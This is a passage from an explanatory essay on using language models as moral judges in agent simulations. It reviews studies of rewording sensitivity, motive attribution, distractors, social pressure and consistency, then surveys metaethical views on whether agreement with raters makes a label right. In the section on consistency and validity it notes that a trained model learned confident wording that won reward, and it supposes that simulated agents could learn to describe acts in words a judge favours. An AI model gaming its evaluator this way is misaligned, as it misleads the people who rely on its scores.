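A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model gives the same ratings as people, because doubling all its ratings would leave the correlation unchanged. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison led by Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions of two OpenAI models correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.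 The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. A simulation that labels an act "ethical" whenever a model rates it above zero could therefore apply the label to many acts that people consider neutral.

### When a few words change

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well because the scenarios resembled text they had been trained on. To test this, they changed the meaning of each scenario by changing only a word or two. Some of the 374 participants rated the original scenarios and the others rated the reworded ones. The researchers warned both people and models that strange wordings were not errors. The table shows average ratings before and after the change.

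| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave his coat to someone when it was cold | "warm" for "cold" | 3.09 → 1.41 | 3.04 → 3.50 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | "into" for "cross" | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |
| Worked to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" for "wrongfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | "shave" for "shame" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
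| Set traps to kill stray cats | "rats" for "stray cats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 acts, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The models' correlations with people's ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the drop, because with nearly 190 raters per version and a typical spread of about 2.2 points, each average is accurate to within about 0.3 points.

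GPT-4o-mini's ratings largely follow the type of action, regardless of circumstances or outcome. It rates giving away a coat as good whatever the weather, and helping a man in a wheelchair as good wherever he ends up. A designer who uses a model to avoid a crude rule like "donate is always ethical" could therefore end up with the same rule in a form that is harder to notice.

Llama and Centaur did better. Their ratings moved by 1.18 and 1.25 points on average, though often on different acts from the ones where people's ratings moved. All four models are old, and newer ones may respond to more of the changes. Some of the reworded acts were bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, but simulated agents do bizarre things too, especially when whether they donate is random.

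### The same verdict with different motives

A model may reach the same moral verdict as people but interpret the act differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two groups of 125 and 742 people. Everyone read about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They then rated the physician's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales.

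The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Lowest and highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62, +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62, +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65, +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07, −0.31 |
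| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38, +0.49 |

People rated a physician who reported the fraud as more dutiful and slightly more hostile, but no more eager to help, whereas every model rated the same physician as more eager to help. People who saw the physician as hostile also tended to think less of the physician's character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models.

A researcher who looked only at moral character would have missed all this, because the models' averages for the four versions of the story correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in the comparison with the smaller group. Wu and Dreher point out that four averages are very few to correlate. Llama rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08, and still reached a correlation of 0.92.

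The mismatch matters when people's judgement of an act depends on its motive, as with the vaccination drive that served as cover for the CIA. A model that tends to see helpful intentions might approve of such a drive more readily than people would, although Wu and Dreher tested only whistleblowing.

### Irrelevant details and social pressure

A model that reads a simulation's log also reads details irrelevant to the act it is judging, such as what the agents ate and whether it rained. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, measured how such details affect models' moral judgements. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as descriptions of a picnic or a foul smell. They placed each text before moral questions from existing collections and compared four models' answers with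 the answers the same models gave to the questions alone.

In one collection, the model chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant texts lowered the small model Llama 3.2's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 per cent on average, even in clear cases. Pleasant and neutral texts lowered it too, so part of the effect may have come from adding any text at all. In another collection, the models judged other people's everyday acts, which is closer to a simulation judge's task. An unpleasant text raised the probability of Qwen3, also a small model, answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 per cent. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models, showed no significant change on this task, which is a good reason to prefer a larger model as judge.

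Irrelevant circumstances affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. But raters who work separately are in different circumstances, so averaging their ratings removes much of the effect. Averaging ten runs of one model on the same log doesn't remove the influence of a detail in that log, because every run includes it.

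The log may also contain other agents' opinions of the act. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reason. On moral questions with two options, a strong hint towards the benchmark's answer corrected 36.8 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and a strong hint away from it reversed 37.1 per cent of their right ones. On factual questions the figures were 40.2 and 31.8 per cent, so the models followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones.

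Kim and Flanigan's data show that hints change models' moral answers, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that models are insensitive to the direction of moral pressure. Before any hints, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions, which is what guessing would produce. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, "helpful" and "misleading" hints are both simply hints to switch, and similar rates of switching would be expected. Still, GPT-4o changed about one moral answer in seven under strong hints, and GPT-4o-mini changed about two in three, so a model used as a judge that reads "everyone in the village praised the nurse" may be repeating the villagers' opinion.

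Kim and Flanigan cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found that language models show amplified versions of some human biases in moral decisions, including the omission bias that Ritov and Baron found in vaccination choices. Some errors also come from the wording of the question, because the models' decisions could flip depending on how a yes-or-no question was framed. "Should the nurse vaccinate?" and "Should the nurse refrain from vaccinating?" could therefore produce different labels for the same act, so a designer should ask both.

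### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when only the presentation changes, such as the order of the two options. Here, it is valid if its verdicts match people's judgement. A program that labelled every act "ethical" would be perfectly consistent but not valid. Greater consistency raises the noise ceiling on a judge's agreement with people, but its actual agreement may remain far below that ceiling.

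De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, showed that a model's judgements can be consistent without being valid. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works and used a logic program to confirm that the character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and training rewarded those it judged to be better argued. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also improve the model's judgement.

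| Result on separate tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training halved the inconsistency, but the model still sided with whoever told the story nearly half the time, and it got slightly worse at fables. It also learned to sound more certain, using words such as "must" and "should" much more often. Of the style features the researchers measured, these words had the strongest association with reward. Agents in a simulation that rewards them for a model's approval might likewise learn to describe their acts in words the model favors.

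After training, the model was less consistent as a judge, despite its gain in consistency elsewhere. When it compared pairs of arguments that people had also rated, it gave no stable preference for 33.5 per cent of them before training and 47.3 per cent afterwards. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, so the changes may differ in size in larger models. Even so, getting the same label from a judge in 95 per cent of repeated runs does not show that the labels are right.

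Giving a model an established test of morality, as psychologists do with people, would be a convenient way to certify it. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much someone values care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. They compared each model's scores with the advice it gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. If the questionnaire works for models, those that score high on authority should tend to advise against defying a boss.

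The scores did not reflect the advice. Scores on tests of sexism and racism also did not reflect how the models wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods, and in some cases the correlation was negative. The models' answers were fairly stable under small rewordings but much less stable when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. A designer therefore has to test a model on the task it will perform in the simulation. The morality result also depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's ratings of the advice.

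### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if people who question it cannot tell its answers from a human's. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version in which the questions are about morality. They noticed that a machine could fail by giving answers recognisably better than a person's, so they also proposed a comparative version in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

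Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that a test based on imitation is the wrong standard. A machine could pass by deception or with poor reasoning, and one that matches human behaviour might be doing worse than it could. They preferred to verify the design, by building systems with reasoning that people can inspect and that reliably produces the behaviour. This approach would suit the verified aircraft of Dennis and colleagues much better than a language model.

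*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tried both versions with GPT-4. Sixty-eight philosophy undergraduates explained why each of ten acts, from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

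The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The margin was moderate, with GPT-4 winning an average of about two more of the ten pairs than the students on agreement. GPT-4 failed the original test, because once participants knew that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it 58 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the act.

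Neither result shows that GPT-4's verdicts match what people would have judged. In the armed-robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both call the act wrong, so a preference between them can only concern the explanation. Suppose that people, judging for themselves, would call five of ten acts wrong. A student gives the same verdicts but explains them poorly, while a model calls all ten acts wrong and gives well-written explanations. Readers might prefer the model's answer in most pairs, although its verdicts match theirs on only five acts.

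Garcia and colleagues found in 2024 that models' moral judgements shifted more than people's when a dilemma was framed differently. Yet Schröder and colleagues report that participants often preferred GPT-3.5's justifications in emotionally charged scenarios. Participants also agreed less with an answer if they believed a machine had written it, so preference can depend on beliefs about the author as well as on the verdict.

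A defender of the comparative test could argue that when people change their minds after reading GPT-4's reasons, their new judgement may be more considered than the old one, and a label could reasonably aim to match it. But a fluent argument for the opposite verdict might have persuaded them too. Researchers could test this by giving different groups of readers equally polished arguments for opposite verdicts on the same act. If each group agrees with whatever it read, its agreement is mostly evidence of persuasion. To measure how well GPT-4's verdicts match human judgement, researchers need verdicts from people who have not seen GPT-4's answer.

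### Performance and competence

A judge can also match people's verdicts for the wrong reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, proposes a way to deal with this. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote it with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It argues that competence is critical for predicting how a model will behave in future.

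In the village, a model might label the vaccination ethical because the child needs protection, or because the word "vaccinate" usually appears in approving text. Either way, its label matches human judgement of an ordinary vaccination. The two reasons lead to different labels when the nurse knowingly vaccinates a child who is already immune, or gives an injection that the log doesn't call a vaccine.

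Most research so far has tested performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios. Such scenarios can spare the model from having to identify the morally relevant facts, because they contain little else. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. On standard cases, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five aspects of moral competence. On new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Simulation logs are much more like these new cases than the standard ones.

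The designs of Schröder and Shaw can be combined into a practical test. For each act, researchers would write one version that changes something people care about, such as whether the recipient needs the food, and another that changes something they don't, such as the weather. A competent judge's rating should change as people's ratings do in the first version and stay the same in the second. People's ratings of the versions would determine which changes matter, so the researchers would not have to decide. A judge that passed could still be relying on some other cue, but passing with each new kind of change would make that less likely.

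Harding and colleagues, whom Schröder and colleagues cite, argue that if researchers must collect human data to validate a simulated participant, they could simply use the human data instead. This objection is strong when a study needs only a few hundred ratings, but weaker for a run with 41,000 moral acts. People could rate a random sample of 400 acts, and if the model matched them on 85 per cent, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. With ten raters per act, that takes 4,000 ratings instead of more than 400,000. The result would hold only for that model, prompt and mix of acts, so a new version of the model would need a new sample.

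## Whether agreement with people would make a label right

Suppose a label matched people's moral ratings up to the noise ceiling, the highest agreement that inconsistent ratings allow. Whether the label was right about what is ethical would still depend partly on what moral judgements are.

Suppose a disease in a simulated town kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccination programme would prevent all ten deaths, but its side effects would kill six other children. Under a label based on total welfare, the programme is ethical because four more children live. Of 100 raters, 70 disapprove of it, much as many of Ritov and Baron's participants rejected vaccines that would have saved lives overall. Under a label fitted to such ratings, the programme is unethical, and this label matches people's verdicts as well as any label could.

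### What a perfect match would prove

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, give the example of "murder is wrong", which a realist considers true or false regardless of social norms. On this view, raters' judgements are evidence of the moral facts but can be mistaken.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. If each of 101 raters has a 60 per cent chance of judging an act correctly, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if omission bias leads 70 per cent of people to disapprove of any vaccine that kills anyone, the researchers would find 70 per cent disapproval whether or not using the vaccine was right. The ratings would then be no evidence about the vaccine programme, however many people the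 researchers asked.

The noise ceiling does not reveal mistakes that raters share. Researchers calculate it from how consistent the ratings are, and a bias that people repeat every time makes the ratings more consistent. If the raters are biased about vaccines, a label fitted to their ratings reproduces that bias, and a closer match makes the label wrong more consistently.

On a response-dependent view, there are moral facts, but people's responses determine what they are. Philosophers often compare this with colour. A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, and an act is wrong if suitably placed people would disapprove of it. If the 100 raters were suitably placed, their agreement with the labels would be enough to show that the labels were right, because there would be no further moral fact they could have missed.

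It is hard to decide who is suitably placed to judge. If anyone who fills in a survey qualifies, the programme is wrong because 70 out of 100 people disapproved of it. Defenders of response-dependence usually require more, such as full information and a calm state of mind, just as they would disregard how a tomato looks under a green lamp. On their view, agreement with raters supports a label only to the extent that the raters answered under such conditions.

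Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to the moral outlook of some group. On this view, the match between the label and the ratings shows at most that the programme is wrong by the standards of the group the raters represent. If 70 per cent of people in another country approve of the programme, a label fitted to their ratings can be just as correct, and the two labels do not contradict each other.

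Matching a poll may not be enough to make a label right, even for a relativist. If a group's morality were whatever most members said, anyone who criticised the majority would be wrong by definition. A relativist can avoid this by identifying the group's morality with principles its members share, which they may sometimes misapply. For example, the 70 raters might accept other medicines that occasionally kill and have no principle that distinguishes those from the vaccine.

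Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. In emotivism, A. J. Ayer's early version of this view, someone who says "the programme is wrong" is expressing disapproval, much as if they had booed it. The fitted label then predicts who will disapprove. Calling the label "right" expresses a further attitude, agreement with the majority. A doctor who favours the programme can accept every number in the study and still reject the label without contradicting herself.

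Expressivism therefore doesn't imply that the majority's view should prevail. Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, argues that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and error. By saying that the majority is mistaken, the doctor could express disapproval of an attitude she thinks people would give up if they were better informed.

Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie think that people use moral statements to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so all moral claims are false. If they are right, the fitted label accurately predicts which false moral claims people accept.

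### Differences between countries

The largest attempt to collect moral judgements from around the world is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

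Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women.

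People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number, the preference most relevant to the vaccination programme. A worldwide verdict on the programme might therefore depend on how researchers combine the countries. In the Moral Machine data, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. For example, 900 raters might come from a country where 75 per cent disapprove of the programme, and 100 from a country where 20 per cent do. Counting each person equally gives about 70 per cent disapproval, but counting each country equally gives 47.5 per cent, which is less than a majority.

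Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. They also note that official rules can differ from popular opinion. For example, a German ethics commission ruled in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age, but the website's visitors strongly preferred to spare children.

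Some patterns are nevertheless very widespread. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used the same website to study the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. The table shows the average share of respondents in each country who would sacrifice one person to save the five.

| What saves the five | Average across countries |
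|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Diverting it to a track where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Pushing a large man in front of it | 51% |

All 42 countries ranked the three cases in this order, but approval levels varied substantially. Labels that only ranked the cases could match the overall pattern in every country, but it would be harder to match people's judgements by labelling each act acceptable or unacceptable. Average approval of pushing the man is so close to half that most people probably approve in some countries and disapprove in others.

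The study also suggests an explanation for some of the variation. Earlier research had found that people have less trust in someone who would sacrifice one person to save several. In the 2020 data, approval of sacrifice was lower in countries where people find it hard to form new relationships, perhaps because they have more to lose by holding an unpopular opinion. Approving of a vaccine that kills some children might carry a similar risk. A realist would have reason to discount verdicts shaped by fear of losing friends. A relativist could reply that such pressure is part of how a group maintains its morality.

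### Experts and past majorities

Designers who turned to moral philosophers, who have more practice with difficult cases, would still get verdicts that change for reasons that seem irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

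In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. A second scenario, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. The table combines the answers to whichever scenario participants saw first.

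| Description of the options | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Other academics who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be saved | 32% | 43% |
| People who will die | 79% | 83% |

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took much longer to answer, but the effects of wording and order did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

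Some of the evidence is more favourable to philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate the earlier effect on principles. Whichever case they saw first, about 60 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a later experiment with five kinds of framing. Framing again affected philosophers overall. But in a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards one fisherman, the choice between "saved" and "killed" significantly affected only lay people. The researchers acknowledge that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once.

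A panel of philosophers might therefore give one answer about the vaccination programme if asked about six deaths from the vaccine and another if asked about four additional survivors. Researchers should ask raters both versions, whether or not they are philosophers. Even if each philosopher answers both versions the same way, the panel might disagree. One who accepts the doctrine of double effect could approve of the programme because the six deaths are side effects, while another might object that the government may not impose a lethal risk on a child for the benefit of others.

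People can give stable, nearly unanimous answers and still be wrong, which is a more serious problem than unstable answers. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that, until about 150 years ago, people in much of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. A label fitted to their ratings would have marked buying a slave as acceptable, perhaps with a very high kappa.

Realists can say that the majority was wrong. Defenders of response-dependence can say that people who profited from slavery, or who had never listened to those who were enslaved, were not suitably placed to judge it. Expressivists can condemn slavery from their own standpoint, whatever people thought at the time. Relativists have more difficulty, because they seem committed to saying that slavery was right relative to societies that accepted it. They can ask whether the enslaved people, who also lived there, shared the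 supposed consensus. It is also worth asking whose views any rating study leaves out. The vaccine raters, for example, did not include the children who would die with or without the programme.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also consider using the law as the standard. This avoids having to poll people, but the law does not cover most everyday moral questions. Most lies, for example, are legal. People can also disagree about whether a lawful vaccination programme is right.

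### Reflective equilibrium

A designer might respond to these problems by improving people's judgements before using them. John Rawls described one way to do this, called reflective equilibrium. A person sets aside judgements made in haste or distorted by self-interest, then looks for principles that would explain the remaining "considered judgements". When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person revises whichever seems less convincing on reflection. In the wide version, they also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. They reach equilibrium when their judgements and principles fit together and they see no reason to change either.

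Researchers could turn this into a procedure for raters:

1. Each person judges about 60 acts, including the vaccination programme.
2. A program finds simple principles that fit most of the person's answers and shows which answers conflict with them.
3. The person changes an answer, amends a principle, or explains why the conflict should stand.
4. The person reads the best arguments on each side of the remaining conflicts and repeats the third step.
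5. In a later session, the person judges the original acts and some new ones, to check that the result is stable.

Suppose a rater disapproves of the programme but has accepted "save as many children as possible" in other cases. She might decide that her disapproval was a mistake, or she might amend the principle to "save as many children as possible without killing any". If she amends it, she would have to consider whether she also objects to building a hospital, since a child might fall to its death through a gap a builder left in a fence. If she thinks foreseeable accidents differ from side effects, she would need to explain why.

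The procedure would take a lot of raters' time. If each rater needed four one-hour sessions, 100 raters would need 400 hours in total, whereas asking each of them a single two-minute question about the programme would take a little over three hours. Many would also drop out. At the retention rate in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, researchers would need to recruit about 350 people to end up with 100, and those who stayed might be unusually patient or interested in ethics.

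The outcome might also depend on the order in which raters see the cases. The 2012 study found that order can influence which principles philosophers endorse, so two raters with the same initial views could end up with different principles. Researchers can test for this by randomising the order and comparing the final answers. The program could also bias the result by proposing the designer's own formula before the alternatives.

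Even a perfect procedure might leave 60 people against the programme and 40 in favour, all with coherent principles. A realist could say that one group is still mistaken, and a relativist that the two groups have different moralities, but neither answer would give the designer a label that matched everyone's judgement. Hardly anyone has tried such a procedure. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and mention one that uses a reflective equilibrium approach, combining consequences, rules and other influences.

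### The ideal observer

Another proposal is to ask what a better judge would say. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine how everyone is affected. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise like a normal person. On this response-dependent view, an act is wrong if such an observer would disapprove of it.

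Nobody meets the conditions, but researchers could approximate them. They could teach raters the death rates and test their understanding, play them interviews with parents who lost children to the disease or to the vaccine, exclude anyone with a personal stake, and ask each question in several wordings. They would then estimate how approval changes as raters come closer to meeting the conditions, and extend that trend to a rater who meets them fully.

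The projection is the weakest step. Suppose 30 per cent of people who know none of the relevant facts approve of the programme, and approval rises by 4 points with each fact researchers teach them, reaching 46 per cent after four. If there are ten relevant facts and the trend continues, 70 per cent of fully informed people would approve. If approval levels off after the fourth fact, it stays at 46 per cent and the majority still disapproves. The researchers could reduce this uncertainty by teaching more facts, but each one makes the study longer, and they can't teach all of them.

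The choice of conditions can also decide the answer in advance. One way to make raters impartial is to tell them to imagine that they have an equal chance of being any child in the town. Everyone would then prefer the programme because it carries the lower risk of death, as in Ritov and Baron's argument against omission bias, and so would agree with the welfare label. But if being impartial only means having no children of one's own in the programme, a rater can be impartial and still object to killing six children.

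Which of these versions to use is a moral question. So is whether a good judge should be dispassionate, since someone who felt nothing about the deaths might overlook part of what matters. Researchers could run the study with several definitions of the ideal and report whether the verdict changes.

### The dispute over benchmarks

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset combined with a metric for scoring performance on it. The vaccination programme could be one item in an ethics benchmark, with "ethical" or "unethical" entered as the correct answer. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that such a benchmark is impossible. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

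1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers against which to score a system.
2. A ground truth for ethics requires moral facts that researchers can know.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts.
4. So researchers who benchmark ethics take a contested claim for granted.

To score the labels on the vaccination programme, the researchers must first decide which verdict is correct, and that means answering the moral question. The fitted label scores a point if they choose the majority's verdict, and the welfare label scores one if they choose the verdict that saves more lives.

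An ethics benchmark could still be possible despite this argument. A contested claim may be true, and if realism is true, human judgements could provide an imperfect but useful answer key. Response-dependence and relativism also allow for correct answers, since both make moral truth depend on people. Expressivism poses the biggest problem, because if it is true, the benchmark would measure only how well a label predicts attitudes.

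LaCroix considers an anti-realist who welcomes that result. If there are no objective moral facts, the anti-realist says, survey data are as close as anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. LaCroix agrees but calls the point irrelevant, because his complaint is about researchers who present such scores as measures of ethics. He gives the Moral Machine as an example. One of its authors said its original purpose was purely descriptive, but a month after publication three of its authors proposed a voting system for ethical decisions based on people's opinions.

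LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that, even if realism is true, no dataset can cover the practically endless variety of rare situations in the real world, which they call the long tail. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar situation may kill someone, a far more serious failure than a chess program losing a game from an unfamiliar position.

This is a good reason not to certify a car from a list of dilemmas, but it matters less for a simulation. Researchers can sample acts from the run they want to study, and a wrong label on a rare act hurts nobody. Rare acts become a problem again if researchers use the simulation to draw conclusions about actual vaccination policy, which can involve acts that the simulation never contained.

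Tolmeijer and colleagues had offered a partial answer to such worries two years earlier. They accept that objective moral values are controversial and that experts are sometimes deeply divided. But they say the practical importance of these problems "should not be exaggerated", because in many domains dilemmas are rare, and lay people and experts largely agree about what is acceptable. For example, a machine can remind patients to take their pills without insulting them, even if it has no theory of moral truth.

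The reply works for plain gifts and plain thefts, which people would probably judge alike whatever moral judgements turn out to be. It also gives designers a sensible policy of labelling only the acts on which people agree. But widespread agreement makes a judgement true only on some views, and Tolmeijer and colleagues' own example of slavery is a warning against relying too much on agreement.

Agreement also can't show whether the vaccination programme is labelled correctly, because most raters disapprove of it while many public health experts would presumably recommend it. People can disagree about a particular act even in a domain as ordinary as vaccination, so researchers have to check for agreement on each act.

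LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values, because they then have to say whose values they mean. The fitted label could be changed to "approved by most of 100 adults surveyed in this town". This would be accurate on all five views of moral judgement, and a reader who favours the programme could accept it. But the town's health officials could not work out from it whether to go ahead.

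### Miller and Swift on public opinion

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about how much public opinion should count in a theory of justice. In *Justice for Earthlings*, David Miller argues that philosophers should pay more attention to what people actually think about fairness and test theories of justice partly against that evidence. He reasons that a philosopher who relies only on private intuitions may not notice their own biases. In *Who cares what the people think?* (2018), Baderin, Busen and colleagues debate this method with Miller.

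Miller is also a contextualist. In *Two ways to think about justice* (2002), he argues that different principles of justice apply in different contexts, with no single principle underlying them, and that universalists, who seek such a principle, cannot explain why ordinary judgements vary so much. The grapefruit experiments fit his view, since people divided the same fruit differently depending on whether it met a need or satisfied a taste. A universalist can reply that one principle may have different implications in different circumstances. For example, following "Give people what benefits them most" would mean giving medicine to the sick and food to the hungry.

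Adam Swift, another political theorist, is more sceptical, and denies that a belief about justice becomes more likely to be true just because it is popular. He thinks philosophers should listen to people's reasons, but that one person's good reason may outweigh a bad one shared by thousands. He does accept that public opinion affects which policies a democratic government can carry out and which it may legitimately impose.

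Miller's and Swift's positions partly overlap. Miller rejects conventionalism, the view that justice is whatever a society's conventions say it is, so he does not have to accept every majority verdict. Swift can treat widespread disapproval as a sign that a theory may have missed something. They differ over cases where the reasons have been examined and most people still disapprove. Miller thinks the remaining disapproval can count against the theory, while Swift thinks it matters mainly to whether and how the government should act on the theory.

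A designer who followed Miller would first check whether the 70 raters had understood the death rates and would still disapprove after thinking about them. If so, the designer might conclude that total welfare is the wrong principle for compulsory medicine, even if it is right for distributing clean water. A designer who followed Swift would examine the raters' reasons. If the best reason was that parents should decide which risks their children take, the designer would ask whether that justifies letting four more children die. If it did, the designer should change the label because of that argument, not because 70 people accepted it.

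Swift's designer would still need to include public opinion in the simulation, because opposition changes what a programme achieves. Suppose vaccination is voluntary and parents who disapprove refuse it, so that only 30 per cent of children are vaccinated. Ignoring any protection for the unvaccinated, the programme then prevents an average of 3 deaths per 10,000 children and causes 1.8. It saves a net 1.2 lives instead of 4, even if everyone who refused was mistaken about the ethics.
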